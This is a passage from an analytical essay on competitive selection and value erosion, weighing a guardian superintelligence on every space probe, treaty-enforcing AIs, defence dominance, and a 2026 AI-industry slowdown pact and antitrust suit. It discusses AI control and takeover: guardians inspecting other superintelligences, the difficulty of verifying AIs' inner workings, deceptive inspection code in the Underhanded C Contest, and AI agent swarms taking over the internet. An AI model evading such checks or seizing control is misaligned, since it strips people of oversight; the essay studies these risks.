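He and Richerson offer two explanations for small families, and they don't know which matters more. One is that people copy those with prestige, and gaining prestige in a modern city takes years of study and work, which leaves less time for children. People who copy the prestigious then end up copying their small families too. The other is that city people spend less time with relatives and more with colleagues, who have no particular interest in whether they have a baby. If prestige is a large part of the explanation, low fertility has spread through cultural selection, because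 a habit can spread from person to person even if those who adopt it have fewer descendants.

This is a serious objection, since it means falling birth rates don't show that selection has stopped. But it doesn't remove Hanson's problem. A culture whose members have too few children to replace themselves can keep growing only by converting outsiders. Once it has converted nearly everyone, it will shrink unless its members have more children.

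Whether the Amish would then outnumber everyone else depends on whether they keep having many children and whether those children stay Amish. Richerson roughly calculates that Anabaptists, the wider group that includes the Amish, could make up half of North Americans in about 200 years. But he also says that Mormons have mostly made the shift to smaller families already. Hutterite families seem to have shrunk from about seven children to five or six, because new colonies need expensive land and machinery.

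The link between population and innovation is also uncertain. In *robin hanson on cultural evolution*, Hanson says he became alarmed about fertility when he noticed that innovation halts in standard growth models if the population declines. Boyd doubts that modern science depends so heavily on population size. In the models he knows, going from 100 people to 1,000 makes a much bigger difference than going from 1,000 to 10,000, and universities now spread ideas far more efficiently than villages did. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But Hanson's interviewer points out that Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson cites, says his results "are not a forecast".

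AI makes the gloomy forecast harder to believe. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going if it arrived before the population fell too far, though he doubted it would come in time. That doubt now looks much less justified. But AI wouldn't by itself correct bad norms, and AIs competing for work could bring back the strong selection that Hendrycks fears.

Hanson's remedies include dividing the world into many isolated cultures, which would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation, and more war, poverty and disease, which nobody wants. A milder idea is to allow foundations that reinvest everything they earn, which Hanson says a British court ruling in the 1800s prevented. Such foundations would grow until investment returns fell to the growth rate of the economy, and much of the world's capital would then belong to owners who cared about the distant future. This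 is close to Christiano's argument that selection favours patience, except that it depends on removing a legal obstacle.

### How closely fitness would have to match goodness

Hanson's interviewer suspects something circular in Hanson's argument. Hanson wants to save parts of modern culture, such as its commitment to seeking the truth, from the groups that would replace it. But he also thinks the culture is declining because it escaped selection. His position makes sense only if fitness and goodness partly overlap, so that some selection keeps a culture alive without removing what made it worth saving.

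Assadi stresses that fitness and moral desirability are "two different properties", and he sees no reason to assume that they are perfectly correlated. This leaves open how strong the correlation would have to be for the worry to fade.

Suppose there are a million possible ways of life, each with a score for fitness and a score for goodness, both following a bell curve. The correlation between the scores, *r*, is 1 if the fitter way of life is always the better one and 0 if the two are unrelated. If competition picks the fittest, the winner's goodness is on average a fraction *r* of the way from the average to the best available. With a correlation of 0.5, competition gets halfway to the best future, which doesn't sound catastrophic.

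But Assadi thinks the best future could be many times better than a merely good one. Suppose each standard deviation of goodness makes a future ten times as valuable. The best of a million options is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and even a fairly strong correlation then loses most of the value:

| Correlation between fitness and goodness | Average progress from an average future to the best | Typical value compared with the best, if each standard deviation multiplies value by ten |
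|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 89% |

Someone satisfied with a tenth of what was possible would need a correlation of only 0.1 on the first way of counting, but about 0.8 on the second. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation or knows how quickly value rises, but they show that two people could agree completely about how selection works and still disagree about whether it would be a disaster.

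The same calculation applies to deliberate choice. If people choose the future they judge best, *r* becomes the correlation between their judgement and what is actually good. Competition does worse than choice only if fitness tracks goodness less closely than the choosers' judgement does. A sadistic dictator's judgement could easily be negatively correlated with what is good, and in that case competition would be safer.

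The correlation can also change. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, selection made agents more or less accurate depending on what they had to pay for. The link between profit and what people want would weaken if firms no longer needed human customers and workers. But someone with the power to set the rules could strengthen that link, and might then be able to let the competition continue.

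## A guardian superintelligence that enforces limits on competition

A country could try to protect eudaemonic agents by taxing the competitors that are displacing them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that the tax would fail in the long run if the country has rivals, and that only a singleton could sustain it.

A tax can stop selection between agents inside a country without stopping selection between countries. In the earlier example, two groups start out equally rich, and the eudaemonic group's wealth grows by 2 percent a year while the other's grows by 3 percent. If both groups live in one country and its government moves half a percent of the second group's wealth to the first each year, both grow by 2.5 percent and their shares stay the same. But a neighbouring country that contains only the second type grows by 3 percent. If the two countries start out equally rich,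 the neighbour will be about 130 times as rich after a thousand years.

The country might abandon its policy much sooner than that, because a government that expects to fall behind has a reason to cut the subsidy before any rival overruns the country. Eudaemonic activities could therefore shrink long before selection removed them. Selection could also be quick among emulated minds.

A singleton would also grow more slowly because of the tax, but it would have no neighbour to take advantage of this. Bostrom's argument assumes that the richer country can turn its wealth into conquest, or into claims on resources nobody owns yet. A country that could defend itself with very few resources might end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth and still live as it liked.

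### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Bostrom proposes "modifying the fitness function", which means changing which traits help an agent to multiply. The crudest way is to ban whatever threatens eudaemonic agents, such as outsourcing parts of one's mind to specialist modules. But outsourcing may be the best way to do many jobs, so a ban would be very wasteful. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies, which would keep outsourcing in use where it brings the greatest returns, and he would ban only the most dangerous types of agent.

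A singleton would need to restrain only agents that reduced the resources available to eudaemonic ones. Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would prop up the weak. He argues that laws and institutions already help determine who prospers, so nobody is fit or unfit independently of them.

In the example above, the tax needed to hold the shares steady depends on how wealth is divided. If eudaemonic agents had only a tenth of the wealth, a 0.1% tax on everyone else would be enough. Waiting to impose the tax therefore allows a lower rate, but it preserves a smaller share for eudaemonic agents.

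Deciding who qualifies for the subsidy is a harder problem. Any agent that could pass as eudaemonic would collect it, so selection would start to favour good imitations of art and friendship over the real thing. Bostrom's remedy works only if the singleton can tell the difference, which might require it to know which minds are conscious.

### Law across cosmic distances

A singleton would also have to hold together after its members had settled millions of light years apart. Bostrom treats this as a technical problem. The singleton would send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and one of those laws would require colonists to give their descendants the same desire. The law would also require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it had the necessary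 technology.

The checks would have to improve quickly enough that the chance of a new colony defecting falls faster than the number of new colonies grows. If each colony founds two more, the number of new colonies doubles every generation. If the risk that each one defects halves over the same period, the expected number of defections is the same in every generation, and the total keeps rising.

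A more recent idea is to send an enforcer with the settlers, so that nobody has to rely on what the settlers want. A supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) briefly suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and the project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

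Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) develops this suggestion into a fuller proposal. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government whose only role is to protect people from violence, theft and breach of contract.

### Why punishment would come too late

Law enforcement between galaxies can't wait until somebody has broken the law, as police on Earth usually can. If a conqueror seized an inhabited part of Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away, we would find out 2.5 million years later, and a fleet would need at least as long again to get there, giving the conqueror at least five million years to prepare. Civilisations in neighbouring galaxies might not send a fleet at all, because each would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to somebody else.

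Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The delay to the nearest star is about 17 times as long.

Strong defences could protect colonies from conquest, but Forethought lists three kinds of harm they wouldn't prevent, including a wasteful race for unclaimed resources.

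Another is destruction on a cosmic scale. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a powerful enough disturbance might tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, leaving nobody to punish whoever caused it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could trigger this deliberately.

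The third is suffering. A cruel regime could create far more of it than factory farming does today, and the defences that protected peaceful colonies would also protect the regime.

With enough colonies, even a very unlikely failure becomes almost certain to happen somewhere. If one colony in a billion eventually turned cruel, ten billion colonies would include about ten cruel ones. Destroying space itself may be different, because if physics doesn't allow it, no number of attempts would succeed.

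### What each guardian would do

Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to act before the harm is done. Each guardian would have the following tasks:

- It would keep enough power to defeat any challenge within its star system. To do this it might have to monitor heavy industry and inspect every new superintelligence, allowing only those that shared its aims or had no means of interfering with it.
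- It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the guardian on board, or in breach of rules against racing.
- It would prevent prohibited acts, which probably means that it or someone it trusted could check how people used computers and other resources.
- It would enforce contracts between star systems if both sides asked it to.
- It might collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

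The contracts would make new kinds of trade possible, because a guardian at each end could check that both sides keep their promises. Suppose a woman on Earth agrees to run blissful minds on her computers for a man in Andromeda, who agrees to run copies of her in return. Without the guardians, she couldn't tell from a distance what his computers were running. Even if she learned that he had broken his promise, the news would have taken over two million years to reach her, and she would have kept hers all that time.

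The colonists would govern themselves in everything else. Forethought contrasts this with plans to fill the universe with a single kind of happy mind, or to let a wise AI make every important decision.

The guardian has to travel with the first settlers. If it leaves a year later at the same speed, it arrives a year later at every star, and by then the colony may be too strong for it to control or may have launched probes of its own. Probes that are very slow or can't replicate could travel without a guardian, but Forethought admits that nobody knows exactly which probes would be safe to exempt.

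The guardians would also need what Forethought calls "100% reliability", which a footnote defines as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and all of the future. With at least 10²¹ stars within reach, a guardian at each would need a lifetime risk of failure far below one in 10²¹. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties could achieve this. But even proven software could fail if its specification were wrong, because the proof only shows that the program follows the specification.

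### Changing the rules

Rules that nobody can change might preserve a mistake forever. They could stop moral and social progress if they are too broad, and people will find ways around them if they are too narrow. But if the rules are easy to change, anyone who gained control of the updates could rewrite the law for every colony at once.

Forethought would let guardians accept updates from legitimate authorities. All the guardians would adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it, and all would learn to watch for any newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects such discoveries to be rare by then, because science would have advanced a long way before anyone left the solar system.

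Votes are harder to arrange than warnings. Olson calculates that if settlers spread quickly, those in most of the territory could receive some new laws but could never send back a vote. Eventually, the expansion of the universe would carry the most distant settlers too far away to receive new laws either. Regions would need rules for making decisions without the centre, and their laws could then diverge.

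Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that colonies could handle this by all storing the same dispute-resolution procedure before they separate, and following it if they meet again. However, this procedure would be the hardest part of the law to correct, because a region that changed its copy would no longer agree with the others about how to resolve a dispute.

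### Switching the guardians off

Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star, and ideally once the expansion of the universe had carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing could travel between them. A disaster in one group could then no longer spread to the others.

That would take a long time. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's prediction that in about 150 billion years, roughly eleven times the present age of the universe, it will be impossible to travel beyond a few dozen of the nearest galaxies.

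Forethought thinks most lives might come after the guardians are switched off, especially if civilisation lies dormant for billions of years and saves its resources for later. Only a small fraction of people would then live under a guardian's surveillance. But most opportunities for cruelty would also come after the guardians had gone, which weakens the case for them as a protection against suffering. Forethought concedes that switching them off would leave this risk in place.

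### One design or many

If every colony had a guardian of the same design, a single hidden flaw would affect them all, and nobody could easily intervene because each guardian would be the strongest power in its system. Using different designs would avoid a shared flaw but make it more likely that at least one guardian is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others, and that each design guards an equal number of colonies:

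| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | one in 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 63% | practically none |

The expected share of colonies with a flawed guardian is 1 percent in every row, so the best choice depends on how far the harm can spread. If one rogue colony could destroy everything, a single design is safest, because each extra design adds another chance of disaster. If the harm stays local, as when a regime mistreats its own people, using many designs does not raise the expected harm and almost rules out the worst case, in which every colony has a flawed guardian.

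Another option is to give every colony several guardians that check one another. Suppose each colony had three guardians, one of each of the same three designs, and any two could overrule the third. The system would then fail only if at least two of the designs were flawed, which has a probability of about 0.03 percent. This is much better than any row of the table, but it assumes that the flaws are independent. Guardians trained in similar ways could easily share a weakness.

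### Surveillance and the narrow mandate

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution would need to control only a few things to stay in power indefinitely: very destructive weapons, unauthorised travel to places it doesn't yet govern, and possibly, though they think it unlikely, the spread of certain ideas. It could afford more surveillance if necessary. They estimated in 2022 that computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, and they expected the price to fall so far that an AI could watch every person full time for a small fraction of total output.

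Forethought hopes that guardians could watch large industrial sites and leave individuals alone. It would also enforce some rules more strictly than others, because a few people evading their galactic taxes would do little harm, but one successful attempt to destroy space would kill everyone.

It accepts that no government today should have such power, because technology for finding terrorists can also find political dissidents. But it argues that engineers may eventually build AI with a precisely limited role. An AI inspector could search a laboratory, report only whether it had found a weapon, and then erase everything else it had seen, whereas a human inspector would remember it. Forethought calls such guarantees a crux and "would probably oppose" the whole scheme without strong assurance that a guardian would enforce only the narrow code.

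The three kinds of harm differ in how narrow the code could be. A rule about probes is fairly easy to write and enforce, because a launch is a large physical event. A rule against destroying space might cover only a few kinds of machine. A rule against vast suffering would require the guardian to examine any computer that might be running minds, decide which of those minds were conscious, and judge how they felt. The AI Futures Project's supplement acknowledges that even defining torture and slavery precisely might take a superintelligence considerable thought. So Forethought's condition looks achievable for the first two harms, but a guardian that also prevented suffering would need a great deal of discretion and access to almost everything.

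Even a narrow code would not remove the danger of a bad singleton that lasts forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government nobody can overthrow could still let its people change the law by voting. But people would have no way to resist if it stopped counting their votes.

### Building the first guardian

The guardians in space would need a predecessor on Earth, or at least a government able to stop anyone from launching without a guardian. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes such a predecessor. In its scenario, the ASI is the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, made when engineers know how to make AI reliable but the race to superintelligence threatens to end in war.

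This AI would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a rival to it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail, and if necessary destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would improve its own abilities over time so that it could safely allow others to build more capable AI. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it, but only by consensus.

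The guardian would also block early claims to space. The essay imagines that England signed a treaty in 1700 giving it the whole Milky Way beyond Earth in exchange for parts of Canada. We wouldn't consider ourselves bound by that treaty, because the signatories didn't speak for us and didn't know what they were giving away.

Readers raised several objections. One thought a worldwide monopoly on force came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and preferred several guardians with separate territories, so that people could move to the one they liked. This reader also saw it as an advantage that some guardians might let people leave for space freely. But that would make Forethought's scheme fail, because a single unguarded colony could found many more.

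Another objection is that the powers might refuse to create the guardian until they had agreed on how to divide up space, which is one of the questions it was supposed to let them postpone. States now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If a guardian rules out war, something else has to determine what happens when talks fail. On Earth, each side could keep what it already owns, but that rule wouldn't settle who gets the stars, because nobody owns them.

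### Who gets the stars

A guardian that enforced property rights for billions of years would make the first division of property matter enormously. *If stars were given out today* works out what would happen if people received the stars of the Milky Way in proportion to their present wealth:

| Net worth | Share of people | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 3.7 |
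| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 30 |
| More than $1 million | 1.5% | 400 |

An equal split of the Milky Way's stars would give everyone about a dozen. If people divided all the reachable galaxies instead, even each person in the poorest group would get the equivalent of about 3 percent of the Milky Way, so nobody would be poor by present standards.

*AI 2040* would distribute claims widely and let people sell them. Its epilogue accepts that some people would buy up others' galaxies, so wealth from before superintelligence could become permanent ownership of much of the universe. One critic objects that this inequality would be in lifespans rather than luxuries, because someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much energy for running a mind as someone with one, and could live about a thousand times as long. The critic would ban the sale of claims, citing Russia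 in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few owners soon controlled most of the economy.

Another option, mentioned in the supplement, is to distribute resources gradually, with a tenth given out now, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. This would let people correct early mistakes, but if later rounds gave an equal share to each person alive at the time, anyone who copied herself a million times would receive a million shares. That would reward the multiplication a guardian is supposed to restrain. Counting all the copies as one person would help, but someone could still raise a million loyal descendants who weren't copies.

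Dividing space among governments could give a dictator a fraction of the universe and a guardian to protect it from outsiders. A ban on vast suffering would limit what he could do, but if the guardian's code prohibited little else, he could still rule an enormous number of people for as long as he liked.

A reader who replied to Forethought suggested testing such arrangements before anyone leaves the solar system, by increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong. *On owning galaxies* is more sceptical, and argues that expecting today's property rights to survive superintelligence is a failure of imagination. A guardian is one of the few proposals that could preserve those rights, but whoever controlled its design could just as easily have it enforce different ones.

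### Civilisations from other planets

A guardian on a human probe could not bind aliens. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. To aliens, a singleton that began on Earth would be one more local power, so Bostrom's argument about countries would apply to it too.

This might not matter for a very long time. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by Hanson and others, estimates that we could meet an expanding alien civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Finnveden and colleagues, relying on a later version of the model, think it will probably take billions of years even to see one. The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared implausibly early. If intelligent life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, most of it should arise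 much later, on planets that last far longer than Earth. In the model, expanding civilisations fill the universe before then, so any civilisation that finds it empty must have appeared early.

The fact that we see no alien civilisations may tell us little about how long we have before we meet one. Hanson's model assumes expanding civilisations are easy to see, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without visibly changing the regions they occupy.

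Rules against racing would lose us little territory to an expanding alien civilization. Suppose aliens a billion light years away start expanding at nearly the speed of light, and a guardian delays our own equally fast expansion by a million years while people debate the rules. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the two civilizations would meet 499.5 million light years from Earth instead of 500 million.

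If territory at the border was easy to defend, each side could keep its own laws. Otherwise, the side that had spent less on weapons and more on things worth having could lose those things, and a guardian that foresaw this might start to demand the same sacrifices as unrestrained competition. Bostrom suggested in 2024 that advanced civilisations might instead coordinate on shared norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that this assumes at least some aliens are rational in a way we would recognise and can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without ever communicating.

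## Treaties and strong defences as alternatives to a single authority

A guardian that polices everyone would be a kind of world government, and many people would rather not have one. Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

1. A world government bans practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
2. Independent powers coordinate well enough to ban those practices by agreement.
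3. Defence becomes so much easier than attack that each community can ignore its competitors.

He thinks a world government could form by consent, if bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency gained the power to enforce their decisions, or by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent. A similar leap by a country that already had 15 percent might take it to 95 percent. But the government would also have to last, and even a million years is only about a thousandth of the time Earth will stay habitable.

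### A minimum probability

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They should then think an evolutionary future at least 21 percent likely, since 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. If they also saw a 10 percent chance that humanity would first die out or lose control to AI, the figure would fall to about 19 percent.

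The result is a minimum because a world government or a treaty could exist and still fail to stop the erosion. If the three factors were equal, each would have to be less than about 0.22 for the result to fall below 1 percent. Being 99 percent sure of one condition would also be enough. Assadi argues that dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence about how the future will go, but he doesn't defend any particular estimate.

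Assadi acknowledges that the bound holds only if competition is certain to decide the outcome whenever all three conditions are absent. If competition decided the outcome only half the time, the same numbers would give a minimum of 10.5 percent. Someone who agrees with Ricón that people escape most traps, or who thinks selection is too slow to matter, can therefore accept all three of Assadi's factors and still reject his conclusion.

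### Why rational powers fail to agree

If an unrestrained race makes everyone worse off, the competitors should be able to find an agreement they all prefer. To explain why they often don't, Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states go to war.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe the stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning, the stronger country expects to gain 50 from a war and the weaker one expects to gain 30. Any split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

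Now suppose the stronger country puts its chances at 75 percent, while the weaker one has a secret weapon and puts its own at 60 percent. The stronger country won't accept less than 65 percent and the weaker won't accept less than 50 percent. These demands add up to 115 percent, so no deal is possible. The weaker country could reveal its weapon, but that might help its rival defeat it. If it only claimed to have one, the rival would suspect a bluff.

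Agreeing on the odds isn't enough either, since the stronger country could use whatever it gained to demand more, and no court could hold it to its promise.

### Machines for keeping promises

Better technology might help with both problems. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might one day use something similar to show that it could retaliate after an attack without giving away where its missiles are. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could show whether a leader was bluffing. Assadi warns that technology might equally make deception easier.

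Parties could make their promises binding by putting money in escrow, where a third party holds it and returns it only if they comply. Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed this for environmental treaties, since countries seldom volunteer to pay a fine after breaking an agreement. If cheating would gain a country $10 billion and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit has to be more than $20 billion to deter it. This could work for emissions, but not where a cheater could win control of the world, because it could then take the deposit back.

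More speculatively, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without taking orders from either side. Forethought describes a version in which two countries align all their military and police AIs with the treaty. Each country would need to verify the other's AIs, which would require researchers to understand an AI's inner workings far better than they do now.

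The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, shows how hard this could be. Contestants write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, on a scenario in which two countries have agreed to dismantle warheads. To protect secrets, the inspection software compares each object with a real warhead and reports only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write software that passed its tests but later reported "yes" for fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could get credit for destroying dummies while keeping its weapons.

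The trick might not have worked in a stricter programming language. But that program was short and readable, and nobody can read a large neural network in the same way. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because, if those AIs resemble today's systems, their code may be about as transparent to them as our brains are to us.

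Agreement would also be easier if the parties wanted less from one another. Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so a wealthier world might have less reason to fight. Greater wealth wouldn't have this effect on Shulman's Locusts, who would want the next galaxy as much as the first.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

If treaty bots worked, the result might itself count as a singleton. Assadi admits that the boundary is blurred. He isn't sure, for example, whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely joined the former colonies.

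Bostrom requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, which suggests that a treaty members can leave is not a singleton, however many rules it contains. A treaty would qualify if the machines enforcing it would stop any member from leaving and any outsider from becoming strong enough to challenge it, even if it regulated only one thing and had no president. The nightwatchman proposal is close to this kind of treaty.

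A treaty strong enough to stop value erosion for good would probably be a singleton, and could go wrong in the same ways as any other. A weaker treaty is safer in that respect, but any member can restart the race. Forming a singleton by treaty still differs from forming one by conquest, because each party to a treaty can refuse terms it finds intolerable. Assadi suggests in a footnote that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting world government.

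### The attempt to slow down AI together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports.

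On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down together. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

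Six days after that, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would if they competed, they break antitrust law and give customers less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but if the July statement is right, competition prevents companies from doing that. Fish farmers would be in the same position if the law let each of them run a filter but forbade them to agree to do so. The plaintiffs' suspicion is still reasonable, because rivals who agree to hold back usually do so at their customers' expense, and a cartel could easily claim to be acting for safety.

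A government could settle the matter by permitting the talks. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman saw no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for an exemption. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

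Legal permission would only be a start, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observes that putting the agreement into practice is harder. Public statements give companies no way to see what a rival is training in secret or to penalise one that speeds up again. A deal among American companies also wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei had earlier doubted that anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, since nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a halt. Washington and Beijing would face both of Fearon's problems. Neither could be sure what the other was hiding, and a side that cheated might get too far ahead to be punished.

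### How distance could protect a civilisation

Strong defences would remove the need for agreement. On Earth, defenders have always lost their advantage in the end. Castles and trenches both worked until attackers found a way to beat them. But if technology eventually stops improving, any advantage defenders hold at that point could be permanent.

Rob Wiblin, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, considers a war between two civilisations at this stage. Each uses the energy of every star in its own galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart. The attacker has three main weapons.

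A laser beam arrives without warning. If an attacker could combine the output of enough stars, one beam could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that had been changing course at random.

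Relativistic missiles can correct their aim on the way, but at 90 percent of the speed of light they arrive up to 280,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender only has to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them did.

Invasion ships must carry their own fuel for braking, as settlers' probes would, because they can't count on finding equipment at their destination to slow them down, as Millidge explains in a passage quoted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The defender would also be able to see their exhaust for thousands of years.

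An attacker would therefore probably use more resources than it could gain, unless it wanted to destroy its enemy as an end in itself. Wiblin expects a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first.

This argument is fairly convincing for galaxies, but it covers less than Assadi's third condition requires. It assumes the defender has scattered its people and machines among billions of moving habitats. A young colony on one planet would be as easy to hit as Earth is now. It also assumes the defender can watch its whole galaxy and destroy any enemy probes that start copying themselves there. A civilisation that can do this already has something like a galaxy-wide government. The argument shows that one such government could resist another, but not that settlements within a galaxy would be safe from one another.

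The size of the defender's advantage matters too. In the earlier example, a country that subsidises art and friendship grows by 2.5 percent a year, while its ruthless neighbour grows by 3 percent. If an attacker has to spend five times as much as a defender to win, the neighbour will be rich enough to overwhelm the country after about 330 years, even if the country spends everything on defence. If attackers had to spend a thousand times as much, the country would be safe for about 1,400 years. A fixed advantage only delays defeat while the gap keeps growing, so the defender also needs growth to stop, or distance to limit how much force its rival can bring.

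### Whether colonies would go to war

The philosopher Torres expects defence to fail. In a 2018 Nautilus article, Torres argues that settlers on different worlds will evolve, redesign themselves and develop their own religions and languages until they can barely understand one another. Some may doubt that the others are conscious. Without trust, each colony sees its neighbour's defences as preparations for attack, so both keep arming even if neither wants war. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

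On Earth, people escape multipolar traps by creating a state with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks space is too big for one, since its police would arrive decades too late even at nearby stars. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because with billions of civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. A colony that feared its neighbour could then strike first.

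Torres took inspiration from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that expanding into space makes catastrophe more likely. The threats he lists include "malefic geopolitics" and "hierarchy enablement", according to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*. He doesn't oppose all space activity. Perkovich (2022) quotes his advice to "stay home" for the foreseeable future, put the planet in better order and let later generations decide about the rest. A critic in The Space Review complains that Deudney applies theories about neighbouring countries to space without adapting them. France and Germany always share a border, but the distance between Earth and Mars varies from about 55 million to 401 million kilometres.

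The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in wars between stars, and could destroy whatever an invader had come to take. Even if settlers had claimed 99 percent of the galaxy, billions of undefended stars would remain, so plunder would make no sense. He also dismisses the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres imagined, because scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least ten million years and the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

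Ćirković has the stronger argument on plunder, and a colony that can survive a first strike has less need to know who launched it. His claim that advanced minds would leave aggression behind is weaker. He reasons that aggression comes from natural selection, which such minds will have escaped. But selection would still favour expansion if, as he says in the same reply, an AI bent on making spaceships would outcompete one bent on making paperclips and spread its own values through the universe.

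He is most troubled by the political implications of the case for staying home. People on Earth will also grow more diverse, and they live much closer to their enemies. If diversity leads to war, the same reasoning would justify a Leviathan suppressing diversity on Earth, which he finds repugnant. Staying home would need enforcement in any case, since a single group that left could settle the galaxy. He also points out that if aliens exist, our restraint would leave the stars to them.

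### What strong defences would not stop

Ćirković's undefended stars make war less attractive, but racing becomes more attractive if whoever reaches a resource first can keep it. Wiblin expects a land grab lasting a few million years to determine almost entirely who owns what afterwards. Hanson's settlers would burn resources for speed during this period.

Defences also can't stop the destruction of space itself or a regime's cruelty within its own borders, the other two harms that the nightwatchman proposal addresses. Ćirković thinks we shouldn't worry about the destruction of space, since nobody knows whether empty space is unstable enough for it to happen.

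Even safety from conquest could require sacrifices. People living in the habitats that Wiblin recommends would give up some of the energy they could collect by staying around their stars, and they would have to keep moving and keep watch for billions of years. Before that, as Assadi notes, they might have to give up present comforts to secure their territory. Once secure, a community could keep its art and friendships if it still wanted them.
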